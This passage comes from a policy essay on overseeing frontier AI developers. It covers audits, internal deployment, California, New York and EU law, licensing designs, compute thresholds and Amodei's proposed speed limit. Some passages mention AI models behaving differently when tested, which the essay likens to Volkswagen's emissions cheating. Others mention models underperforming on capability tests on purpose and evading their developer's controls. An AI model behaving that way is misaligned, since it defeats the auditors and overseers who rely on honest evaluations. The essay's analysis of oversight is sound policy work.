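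Brundage and colleagues propose mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and an urgent search for other ways to pay auditors. The Gujarat model would suit frontier AI quite well. Developers could pay into a common fund in proportion to the compute they use, and a public body could assign the auditors. A low-level audit costs a few hundred thousand dollars, so the levy would be trivial for frontier developers.

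### Findings go out of date

Anthropic's August report described its models as of 15 July. METR's review of the misalignment section came out 97 days later, and its review of automated research 113 days later. By then Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5, which the report did not cover. If the pace of improvement on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled, as most of the METR staff who worked on the November assessment judged likely, a three-month delay now leaves as much progress unexamined as a six-month delay did before.

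Placing evaluators inside the company is the most promising remedy in use, because they do not have to wait for a report. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also wants them to examine training while it is under way. Their usefulness to people outside the company depends largely on whether they publish between reports. If they learn of a problem in March but do not describe it until a review the following autumn, only the company can act on their findings in the meantime.

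### Unreleased models can escape examination

In July, Anthropic's most capable model, which it calls Model 2, was not available to any customer. It was slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. Anthropic chose to include Model 2 in the risk report, so METR's reviewers at least read the company's account of it. A test done only before public release would have missed it.

This gap matters more than any other for the concentration of capability in a few people, because exclusive access means having a model that outsiders lack. A developer could keep its best system internal for a year and pass every release test for the weaker ones it sells, without ever breaching a testing agreement. The remedy is to require an auditor to examine a model when staff begin to rely on it, as well as when it is released.

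### Auditors are scarce

Gyges says METR has about 35 employees and thinks only a small fraction of them evaluate models. Six METR employees now work inside Anthropic. Sending six to each of five leading American developers would take 30 people, nearly all of METR's staff.

Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and with the consulting firm Accenture. It has held early talks with Hugging Face. Large firms can supply staff quickly, but few consultants know how to tell whether a model is hiding an ability. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with separate qualifications for different kinds of work, and legal protection for researchers who test models in good faith. AI agents could also do much of the routine testing, but an auditor would then rely on models from the companies it examines.

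Stricter independence rules can also reduce the number of available auditors. Most people who understand frontier training learned it at a frontier developer, so a long waiting period before former employees can work as auditors would exclude many of the best candidates. The sensible compromise is probably to apply strict rules to whoever signs the conclusions and looser ones to technical specialists on the team.

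### An auditor can report but cannot stop anything

After METR called the risk report inadequate, Anthropic was not obliged to withdraw a model, restrict one internally or write a better report. Gyges contrasts this with bank supervision, which Amodei had compared to the embedded evaluators' role. Bank supervisors work for the government and a bank cannot dismiss them, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access at any time.

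An AI model may behave differently during a test than in ordinary use, as some Volkswagen cars did. The company sold about 11 million diesel cars whose software detected official emissions tests and ran the pollution controls fully only during those tests. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University put measuring equipment in three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. One of them, a Volkswagen Jetta, emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

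The researchers published the results of their road tests in May 2014. The tests cost well under $100,000 and revealed the problem, but for more than a year Volkswagen blamed technical issues and unusual driving conditions. It confessed in September 2015, only after American regulators had used their power to block sales by refusing to approve its diesel models for the next year.

The researchers could also get the cars without asking Volkswagen, an advantage that AI auditors often lack. Anyone can similarly test a released model through an ordinary customer account and compare it with the version the developer showed its auditor, but outsiders have no such access to a model that exists only inside the company.

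Financial auditors cannot halt a business either, but companies listed on American stock exchanges must publish audited accounts, so an auditor who refuses to approve them can cause a crisis. In 2000, the year before the energy company Enron collapsed, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned about $25 million from auditing it and $27 million from other work for it. After the collapse, Congress banned auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, moved the choice of auditor from management to a committee of independent directors, and created a board to inspect auditors.

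Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, able to revoke an auditor's accreditation. They also suggest that governments require audits of the AI systems they buy, and that insurers be pushed to say clearly whether they cover AI risks. Under both measures, a bad result would cost the developer money, but the auditor would have no power to forbid anything. They would work best on a developer that needs customers and insurance. An executive keeping a model for private use would care much less about losing a contract, so that case needs a public authority that can act on what the auditor finds.

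### What the law requires

Three sets of rules now deal with outside assessment of frontier developers. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and a voluntary Code of Practice explains how to meet them.

| | Who is covered | Is an outside audit mandatory? | Who sees the result | What can follow a bad one |
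|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with most duties only for those with annual revenue above $500 million | No, but large developers must say how they use outside assessors | The public gets summaries; the state's Office of Emergency Services gets confidential summaries of risks from internal use | No automatic consequence; up to $1 million per violation for misstating risks or breaking the developer's own published framework |
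| New York, RAISE Act | Largely the same companies | No | The public gets the developer's framework; a new office in the Department of Financial Services gets incident reports | No automatic consequence; up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Developers that place general-purpose models on the EU market, with the strictest duties presumed to apply above 10^25 operations | Not under the Act; usually yes for companies that signed the Code's safety chapter | The EU's AI Office, with a public summary in some cases | The European Commission can demand fixes, restrict or recall the model, and fine the developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

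California's legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, that would have required developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. A later law, SB 53, requires disclosure instead. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, when it releases a new model, report the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The developer can lawfully report that none did.

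SB 53 protects employees who report serious dangers. It also makes a company keep its own promises, but this requirement is only as strong as the promises. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays a complaint by the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin that Anthropic's compliance framework contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. Amodei defended the framework as necessary for flexibility. If Calvin is right, California has little to enforce over how Anthropic's staff use an unreleased model, though the Office of Emergency Services still receives the confidential risk summaries.

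The maximum fine for a violation is also small, at $1 million. One audit at the second assurance level costs about that much, so a large developer would not buy one just to avoid the fine. Avoiding a public lawsuit by the state's attorney general is probably a stronger motive.

New York weakened its law before it took effect. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that dropped the ban, cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, and brought most of the text into line with California's law. Among the remaining differences, New York requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days for those that pose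 no immediate danger to life.

The European rules come closest to requiring outside assessment. Under the Code, a developer agrees to have independent evaluators test each model that poses systemic risk, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has searched and found nobody qualified. Because of the second exception, a developer can lawfully skip outside testing when auditors are scarce. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed the Code, and xAI signed the safety chapter. Meta refused, so it must satisfy the Commission in some other way.

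Europe is also the only one of the three with a strong power to act on a finding. The Commission can order its own evaluation by independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. It has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. For a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's limit for a single violation.

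Yet the European duties depend on a developer placing a model on the EU market, so they largely exclude a model that staff in San Francisco use only for internal work. The company's leaders would also still have access to a model after withdrawing it from Europe. Europe's Code expects an audit, but mostly for models on sale. California's rules cover internal use but do not require an audit of it. The risks named in all three places are similar and centre on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. None of the three sets of rules specifically requires an auditor to ask whether a chief executive has sole use of the company's best model.

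Anthropic and other developers made a broader promise at the federal level when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. A pledge lets each company choose the auditor and the terms. Federal legislation could also remove some of the state duties. According to Mowshowitz, a draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress, and that later leaked, would have overridden significant parts of state law. He thought it was not clearly better than passing no bill.

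## Licences to develop or release frontier models

Under a licensing system, a company would need a public authority's permission to train, keep or release a frontier model. The authority could withdraw that permission, giving it a power to stop developers that auditors lack. Neither American law nor the European Union's AI Act requires such permission. A licence would limit what a company and its leaders may do with AI capability at home, but it would not limit capability in a rival state.

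### From trigger to revocation

Governments license banks, medicines and nuclear power stations, and most proposals for licensing AI follow the same sequence of steps. For example, a developer planning a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations would need a licence in a country that requires one above 10^26.

1. The planned run crosses the threshold, so the developer has to apply before training starts.
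2. The application contains evidence, such as tests of smaller models built the same way, a forecast of the new model's abilities, a plan for protecting the weights and an auditor's report on the company.
3. The authority refuses, or grants the licence with conditions. It might require logs of all internal use, pauses in the run for dangerous-capability tests, or two people's approval before anyone removes a safeguard.
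4. Inspectors check that the company keeps to the conditions.
5. The licence expires after a fixed term or when the model changes materially, and the developer has to renew it with new evidence.
6. If the company breaks the conditions, or the model proves more dangerous than forecast, the authority suspends or revokes the licence.

Licensing shifts the burden of proof to the developer. In Europe, a developer can sell a model until the Commission finds grounds to restrict it. Under a licensing system, the developer cannot proceed until it has persuaded the authority, so a lack of knowledge about a risk counts against the developer.

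Whether a developer gets a licence then depends almost entirely on how strong the law requires its evidence to be. METR found Anthropic's evidence far from adequate for ruling out misalignment, but its best guess was that the risk was low. An authority that accepted a best guess would have granted Anthropic a licence, while one that required proof would have refused Anthropic and probably every other frontier developer.

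Revoking a licence is also only a partial limit, because the company still has the model's weights. Revocation can halt a training run or make a developer switch off a public service within hours, as Anthropic did in June. A law could require permission to keep a model as well as to release it, and the authority could then order the company to delete the weights, but no inspector could be sure that nobody had kept a copy.

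### Company, model, training run or data centre

| What needs the licence | When the developer needs it | What it limits best | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | Before it does frontier work at all | Internal use, security, the powers of executives | Companies below the threshold; faults in a particular model |
| The model | Before release | A product that is dangerous in the hands of its users | Anything the company keeps for itself |
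| The training run | Before training | Models that the company never intends to release | Later changes; heavy computation when the model is in use |
| The data centre | Before the operator runs a large cluster | Every customer who trains there | Work spread over smaller sites |

Company licences resemble those of banks, whose regulators judge the managers and internal controls as well as the products. This form deals most directly with a chief executive who wants sole use of an unreleased model, because its conditions can specify who may use which models and who must approve that use. A model licence resembles the approval of a new medicine. Testers can examine the finished model, but by then the developer has had it for months. To license a training run, the authority has to judge a model that does not exist yet from forecasts.

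Licensing the data centre is the most physical approach. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) calls for an international "pause button" that would stop training above a set amount of compute. One of the mechanisms it lists is offline licensing, in which a chip works only while it holds a valid permit. The paper acknowledges that not all such hardware is ready to use.

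One commonly cited threshold for scrutinising a cluster is 10^20 operations per second, or about 101,000 H100s at full speed. A site with 50,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of full speed would fall below this threshold but still perform 10^26 operations in about 58 days. A data-centre licence therefore needs a much lower threshold, or a second limit on the operations used in a training run.

### Counting training operations

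The usual trigger is the number of operations in training, which a developer can estimate in advance:

training operations ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters (the individual weights) and D is the number of tokens in the training data. For each token, the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition to make a prediction. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six.

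| Model | N | D | Operations | Share of 10^25 | Share of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger example | 100 billion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^25 | 120% | 12% |
| Smaller example | 30 billion | 10 trillion | 1.8 × 10^24 | 18% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 33% | 3.3% |

The larger example would cross the European threshold of 10^25 but not the 10^26 threshold of California and New York. The smaller one would cross neither, and neither would V3. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. A regulator who put the full number into the formula would get 6.0 × 10^25 and conclude that V3 crosses the European threshold, so a law has to specify how to count parameters.

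Al Ramiah and colleagues defend the compute trigger because it is objective and lets officials act before a dangerous model exists, without having to guess which danger to test for. But compute indicates less about what a model can do, and two developments are weakening that connection further.

Distillation transfers ability with very few training operations. Alibaba used about 3.5 × 10^24 operations to build the 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek then trained on R1's answers. This further training brought the model close to R1 in mathematics. If the 800,000 examples averaged 5,000 tokens, one pass through them added less than 10^21 operations, under a thousandth of the original run. Including the operations R1 used to write the answers would barely change the model's total.

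The other is computation at the time of use. Running a model takes about 2 × N operations per token, so the smaller example uses 6 × 10^13 operations for an answer of 1,000 tokens. Its user could instead let it reason for 100,000 tokens on each of 100 attempts and keep the best answer, which takes ten thousand times as much computation. The model may then solve problems it would have failed on the first try. The training count excludes this computation, and even if the law included it, the total would rise by less than a millionth. The system's capability therefore depends partly on how many chips its user has, which matters a good deal if the user is an executive who controls a whole data centre.

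A fixed threshold also becomes outdated as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps halving every eight months, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today will take fewer than 10^25 in a little over two years. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that experts revise the threshold regularly and lower it whenever a model reaches a known level of performance with less compute. The European Commission can already change its threshold without a full parliamentary vote. But each reduction subjects more developers to the rules, including universities and small companies, while the most advanced models exceed the threshold by a growing margin.

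A licence requirement could also be triggered by spending or by test results. A spending threshold covers any company that spends heavily, whatever its methods, but misses one that builds a frontier model on a small budget. A capability test measures what officials care about, but it requires a finished model, and the model may underperform on purpose. The most workable arrangement is probably to use compute or spending to decide which developers to examine, and capability tests to decide what they may do.

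### Proposals from 2023 to 2025

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable models and withdraw the licence from companies that broke safety standards. Two months later *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023), written partly by employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, proposed a process for setting safety standards, a duty on developers to register and report, and some means of enforcement. One option for enforcement was to require a licence to release models, and perhaps to develop them.

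In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed a framework that would require companies to get a licence from an independent body if they develop sophisticated general-purpose models, or AI for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. The body could audit applicants, and licensed companies would have to test models before release, manage risks and report incidents.

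Two years later the same senators introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which replaced the licence with compulsory testing. The bill would bar anyone from deploying a model trained with more than 10^26 operations without taking part in a Department of Energy test programme, with a penalty of at least $1 million a day for violations. The department would also draw up options for permanent oversight, including nationalisation, in case AI far beyond human ability seemed likely to arrive. Nationalising a developer would move control of its AI from the company to the state, but that control would still be concentrated.

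Congress passed neither. By October 2026, Illinois had joined California and New York in enacting a law on frontier AI, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) sets out, but all three states let developers decide whether to release a model.

### The employees' letter and Anthropic's draft bill

On 28 July 2026 employees of the leading developers published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the first day, and Willison (2026) counted 1,324 a few days later. They included Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and OpenAI endorsed the effort as a company. According to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), the letter asks the American government to help build tools for slowing AI development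 if that becomes necessary. It does not call for an immediate slowdown or a licence, but it asks for the kind of tools an authority would need to confirm that a training run it wanted to halt had stopped.

Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in October, was much milder than a licence. Under it, the government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would examine developers periodically and report any such risk within 72 hours. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as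 the payment did not depend on the result.

Anthropic's draft AI safety bill leaves the burden of proof with the government and excludes concentration of power from the risks it covers. If a chief executive reserved a company's best model for private use, officials could intervene only if the model also threatened one of the three kinds of disaster in the bill. AI safety advocates objected that the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic promised to revise part of it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

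### Amodei's plan of November 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed a stronger law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators with employee-like access, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and powers to pace the frontier. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, companies would assess the risks whenever they began to train a frontier model or use one internally. The government could block training it judged too risky. Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

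The plan has most parts of a full licence, but a company would not need permission for every run. It also covers internal use, which a licence for release would miss. Unlike the October draft, it would leave most state law in place, since Amodei now wants federal law mainly to set minimum standards that states can build on. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees, and quotes Amodei's condition that complying with the law should not protect a company from being sued for harm.

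The newest idea is a speed limit, under which a developer that has trained a much stronger model would wait before using it to help build the next one. Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, recommended waiting 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted only 14 days for itself (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026).

The real delay is shorter than the wait, because researchers keep working with the older model. If the wait is w days and the new model would speed up research by a factor of s compared with the old one, researchers do in w days what would have taken w/s days with the new model, so they lose w × (1 − 1/s) days. If the new model makes research 1.5 times as fast, they lose about 5 days in a 14-day wait and 30 in a 90-day wait. If it makes research five times as fast, they lose about 11 and 72 days. The rule therefore delays research only a little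 while models improve slowly, but much more when they improve very fast, which is the case Amodei is worried about.

Even then the loss can never exceed the wait. Häggström (2026), who wants development to stop altogether, calls the 14 days hopelessly inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He supposes that six more generations of Claude would follow once AI began to improve itself, so the waits would add up to 84 days at most. With Amodei's own range, they would add up to 12 to 18 months. The criticism of the 14 days is fair, but even two weeks gives evaluators some time to examine a model before a company's research depends on it.

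Anthropic has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei called "very substantial" given how close American developers are to one another. The delay shows that a leading company can survive such a condition, but Anthropic can end it whenever it likes. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded the same day with their own proposals, including shared safety standards and evolving limits on how intelligent AI systems may become (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*).

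### California's SB 27

On 8 December California state senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which would make some of these ideas binding from April 2027. It covers a developer that has spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year and has trained at least one model with more than 10^25 operations. Such a developer could devote only a set share of its compute to frontier research. For a set period after a frontier model's weights last changed, it could only train the model further, evaluate it, or use it to serve customers or do safety and security work. In *Analyzing SB 27* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, who advised one of the bill's sponsors, support it as a way to slow AI development.

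During that period, customers could use a model that the developer's own researchers could not yet use to build its successor. Most developers now do the opposite. The list of permitted uses would apparently also bar a chief executive from using the model privately until the period ended. It would not require the company to offer the model to customers.

| Proposal | Must the developer wait for permission? | What happens to internal use |
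|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework, 2023 | Yes, from an independent body | Conditions could cover it |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act, 2025 | It must take part in federal tests before deployment | Largely outside the ban |
| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | No, but officials could block a model that posed an imminent disaster | Officials could block it on the same grounds |
| Amodei's plan, November 2026 | Not routinely, but officials could block risky training | Risk assessments, evaluators inside the company, a wait of 60 to 90 days |
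| California's SB 27, December 2026 | No | A cap on research compute and a delay before research use |

### The American review before release

The United States has a voluntary review instead of a licence. President Trump created the review by executive order on 2 June 2026. He had postponed a signing planned for 21 May, and the final text cut the government's review window from 90 days to 30, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

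The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to set up a classified test of how well AI models can attack computers. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* explains that the result determines whether a model is a "covered frontier model". Its developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before release. Using a measured ability as the trigger avoids the weaknesses of counting operations. But the threshold is secret, so a developer cannot plan around it as it can plan a training budget.

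The law firm Alston & Bird notes that the order expressly disclaims any authority to create licensing, preclearance or permitting requirements. According to Just Security, the administration could not lawfully have created them without a statute anyway.

Officials finalised the detailed framework in August but did not publish it (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). In mid-October, Conner (2026) still could not establish in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* which models the framework covered, who had seen it, or whether a participating developer could also share its model with other governments. The last point matters to Britain, whose AI Security Institute also tests American models.

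The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is "voluntary" in name only. The think tank has a good case, given the pressure on OpenAI over GPT-5.6 (also described in Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing*, 2026) and the threat of another letter from BIS. A company that refuses a review breaks no law, but it cannot know what will happen next. Because the framework is secret, outsiders cannot tell whether officials have used it to hold back a model.

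Of the six steps of a licence, the American system has a trigger, a review and perhaps some informal conditions. The order itself does not provide for inspection, renewal or a formal decision that the company could challenge. The process begins when a developer wants to release a model, so a model kept inside the company need never be reviewed.

### Registration in China

China has the closest thing to a working licence. The Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies put the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services into force in August 2023. If a service can influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice means almost any public chatbot, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file the service with the authorities. Although this is officially called filing, the provider cannot lawfully open the service to the public until the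 regulator accepts it. The Administration had listed 346 services by the end of March 2025. A product built on a listed model needs only a simpler local registration.

A 2024 technical standard sets out what the provider must prove. The provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 per cent of the model's answers must be acceptable. The provider also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse 95 per cent of them. The standard lists 31 kinds of risk, starting with content that goes against "core socialist values", followed by discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and violations of privacy.

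The measures apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China. They exempt research and internal use, set no limit on training compute and require no permission to train a model. They do not cover a developer that publishes weights for foreigners to download unless it also runs a public service in mainland China. Registration therefore controls what Chinese users can read much more than who holds the most capable AI. It does give the state leverage over every large developer, because a company that displeases the regulator can lose its home market.

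China's regulator has handled hundreds of licence applications while Chinese developers have kept releasing strong models. This shows that a government can process software licences at the speed of the industry, contrary to a common objection. But the regulator checks a list of answers, which is far easier than judging whether a model could help someone build a weapon or has a secret loyalty.

### Moving abroad, publishing and keeping models inside

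A developer could avoid a licence requirement by training in another country. Export controls could make this harder under a federal law, because the foreign direct product rule also covers chips abroad, and Washington could make the export of a large cluster depend on its owner holding a developer licence. A state law is easier to escape, because a company can move its researchers and data centres to another state, although it would still want customers in California.

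Foreign competitors are a more serious problem. Stratfor warned that the June measures could slow American innovation and hand Chinese developers a victory. Amodei's answer, as Mowshowitz summarises it, is that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. But long waits could use up that lead. Suppose each new model doubles the speed of research, so that a 90-day wait sets progress back 45 days. With four generations in a year, the delays would total 180 days, which is about how far Moonshot's Kimi K3 lags in hacking. If Chinese developers kept their pace, the American lead would be gone within a year. They would probably slow down too, because they learn from American models, and tighter chip controls could widen the gap. A long wait is still much safer for the United States if those controls hold or if China agrees to something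 similar.

An authority cannot revoke access to a model once its weights are published, so it would have to treat publication as a final decision and demand stronger evidence than for API access. A developer could first offer the model through an API for some months, so that officials could see how people misused it while they could still intervene. Willison notes that Anthropic, which worries about attacks using open-weight models, said in July that it had never advocated banning them. American licences would not apply to Chinese weights already on the internet, and licensing large data centres would limit only those who wanted to run those models at scale.

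A licence that applies only to releases would miss internal models, as release tests do, and may encourage a company to avoid releasing its best model. To cover internal models, a law would have to start the licensing process when training begins or when staff first use a model for real work, as Amodei's plan does. Enforcement would depend on the same compute records and staff interviews as an audit, because no customer would notice an undeclared model.

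### Who decides

A licensing authority would need the same scarce specialists as auditors do. The government already has some at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which has tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's models before release since 2024, with the companies' consent. Licence fees could pay for a larger staff, as they do at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which recovers most of its budget from the operators it oversees. Registered private evaluators could do part of the work, but an authority that could not judge their reports would in effect leave the decision to them. An underqualified authority might refuse anything it did not understand, or approve whatever the largest companies told it was safe, which is a form of regulatory capture.

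Political discretion is harder to remove by design. The James Madison Institute warns that any choke point will become a tool of political power for whichever administration inherits it, and prefers that developers share new models with CAISI a few weeks before release. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* draws nearly the opposite lesson from the June order against Anthropic, arguing that the administration had created the worst version of a licensing system, with no formal testing process or agreed thresholds, and that officials should have had a statute made for the purpose. The order supports Transformer's argument more than the institute's. Officials were able to switch off a model without a licensing law, and the lack of one only meant that they acted without published criteria.

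A statute could require written reasons, a deadline for each decision and a quick appeal to a court. Those protections would also help a licensing requirement survive a First Amendment challenge, since American courts have treated some computer code as speech and distrust any rule that requires permission to publish. But judges can only enforce fairly precise criteria, which developers can design around, so Congress would have to give the licensing authority some discretion, which it could abuse.

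Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reported that federal legislation has largely stalled, but that Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027 and their leaders have called for a bill. They would still need the signature of a president who has dismissed calls for regulation, or enough Republican votes to override his veto.

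## How the tools can themselves concentrate capability

The companies asking Congress for a law on frontier AI already build the best models, and critics suspect that such a law would mainly protect their position. Export controls raise a similar suspicion because, when they work, they increase the controlling state's share of the world's compute. Restrictions on who may use a dangerous model also raise it, because someone has to decide who gets access.

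### When one state's controls work

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squared shares of all holders:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The index is 1 if one holder has everything and 1/n if n holders have equal shares.

Suppose three states hold 75, 15 and 10 units of compute. The index is 0.75² + 0.15² + 0.10², or about 0.60. If the first state's export controls halve the second state's holding, the total falls to 92.5 units and the index rises to about 0.68. The first state's share grows from 75 to 81 per cent, although its own holding is unchanged.

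This example assumes that nobody makes the missing chips. But TSMC has had far more orders than it can fill, so a chip that the US government keeps from a Chinese buyer probably goes to someone else.

| What happens to the 7.5 units | Resulting shares (%) | Index |
|---|---|---|
| The second state keeps them | 75, 15, 10 | 0.60 |
| Nobody makes them | 81.1, 8.1, 10.8 | 0.68 |
| The first state buys them | 82.5, 7.5, 10 | 0.70 |
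| The third state buys them | 75, 7.5, 17.5 | 0.60 |

If the third state buys the chips, concentration hardly changes. But some American rules steer supply towards Americans. For example, the H200 rule protects American orders, and the November rule exempts American-owned buyers.

The index also depends on how one groups the holders. By Epoch AI's estimates, the index for AI compute is above 0.5 when chips are grouped by the country where they ended up, but between 0.1 and 0.2 when they are grouped by the company that owns them. Neither figure shows whether one executive can use all of a company's chips without supervision.

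The index also doesn't show whether the holders check one another. Two equal rival states have an index of 0.50, lower than the 0.60 in the example, but they might race each other and neglect safety. A state counts the same whether or not its courts can overrule its leader. Supporters of the controls accept a larger American share because they trust American institutions more than Chinese ones. That preference is reasonable, but it makes the American institutions more important. Forethought warns that if one country gained extreme dominance through AI, people who staged a coup there could effectively control the rest of the world.

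### Sovereign AI and what it costs

After the June order cut off Anthropic's foreign customers, the French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight. One response is sovereign AI, meaning national control over the models, chips or data that a country depends on. Woodward and Rogoyski compare it with Galileo, Europe's satellite navigation system. The mere possibility that the United States could deny others its GPS signal in a crisis led Europe to build Galileo, despite decades of alliance.

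Frontier AI is hard to duplicate. A cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of power. The European Union hopes to mobilise €200 billion for AI, including four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each. Five would have about 500,000 chips in total, fewer than the roughly 550,000 in SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 data centre. European factories also pay roughly twice as much for electricity as American ones, and Europe would still import the chips.

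The United Arab Emirates has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI at home and abroad since early 2024. In return for American chips, it accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China. American involvement is common in sovereign AI projects. Woodward and Rogoyski cite CNAS's finding that about 70 per cent of these projects have a foreign partner, and that four-fifths of those partners are American. The index counts chips in Abu Dhabi as the Emirates' holding, but the US government keeps much of the control over them.

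A smaller country can do something useful for far less:

- Running open-weight or licensed models on domestic hardware for government and essential services costs tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars.
- Adapting an open-weight model to a national language costs single-digit millions.
- Keeping a staff able to test models independently costs tens of millions a year.

These measures keep a ministry or hospital running if a foreign supplier cuts it off, but they don't give a country a frontier model. They depend on somebody publishing good weights, which Washington may also try to restrict. In July 2026, reports that the government might limit access to Chinese open-weight models drew objections from 179 founders and companies, and then from a coalition that included Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, OpenAI and Anthropic were making the opposite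 case in Washington, though Anthropic says it has never advocated a ban. Woodward and Rogoyski advise dependent states to keep their own copies of lawfully obtained weights in case of a later ban.

### Fixed costs of compliance

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan for federal legislation "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that ends up serving the industry it is meant to restrain. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that this is the normal outcome, because companies care far more about the details of a rule than voters do. Sacks's main economic argument is that audits and assessments are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" (quoted in VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*), though he gave no figures.

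Suppose an audit, a compliance team and paperwork cost $5 million a year. That would be 0.01 per cent of revenue for a developer with annual revenue of $50 billion, but 25 per cent for one with $20 million.

Evidence from other industries supports Sacks about the direction of the effect. The economist Stephen Ryan studied American cement makers after the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act, which required large plants to obtain operating permits. He estimated that the amendments made entering the industry considerably more expensive, and that the loss of competition cost between $810 million and $3.2 billion. Ryan found that existing companies gained because fewer competitors entered, whereas an ordinary estimate of compliance costs would suggest that they lost money.

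Europe's data protection law, the GDPR, is an example closer to AI. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked which outside technology suppliers websites used before and after enforcement began in May 2018. Within a week, websites had cut their use of suppliers by 15 per cent. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, and market concentration among suppliers, measured by the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, rose by 17 per cent. Google and Facebook gained share. Most of the overall effect had faded by the end of the year.

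But frontier AI costs much more to start producing than cement or website software. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a projection that a single large training run will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. The hypothetical $5 million compliance bill is less than half a per cent of that, so the price of compute keeps out far more companies than an audit would.

Waiting for approval could cost a newcomer much more than the paperwork. A $4 billion cluster that wears out or becomes obsolete in four years loses about $2.7 million in value each day. If a licensing authority took 90 days to approve a training run, the loss would be nearly $250 million. An established developer could use the chips to serve its customers in the meantime, but a new company with no product might have no other use for them. A strict deadline for decisions would therefore help newcomers more than a cheaper audit.

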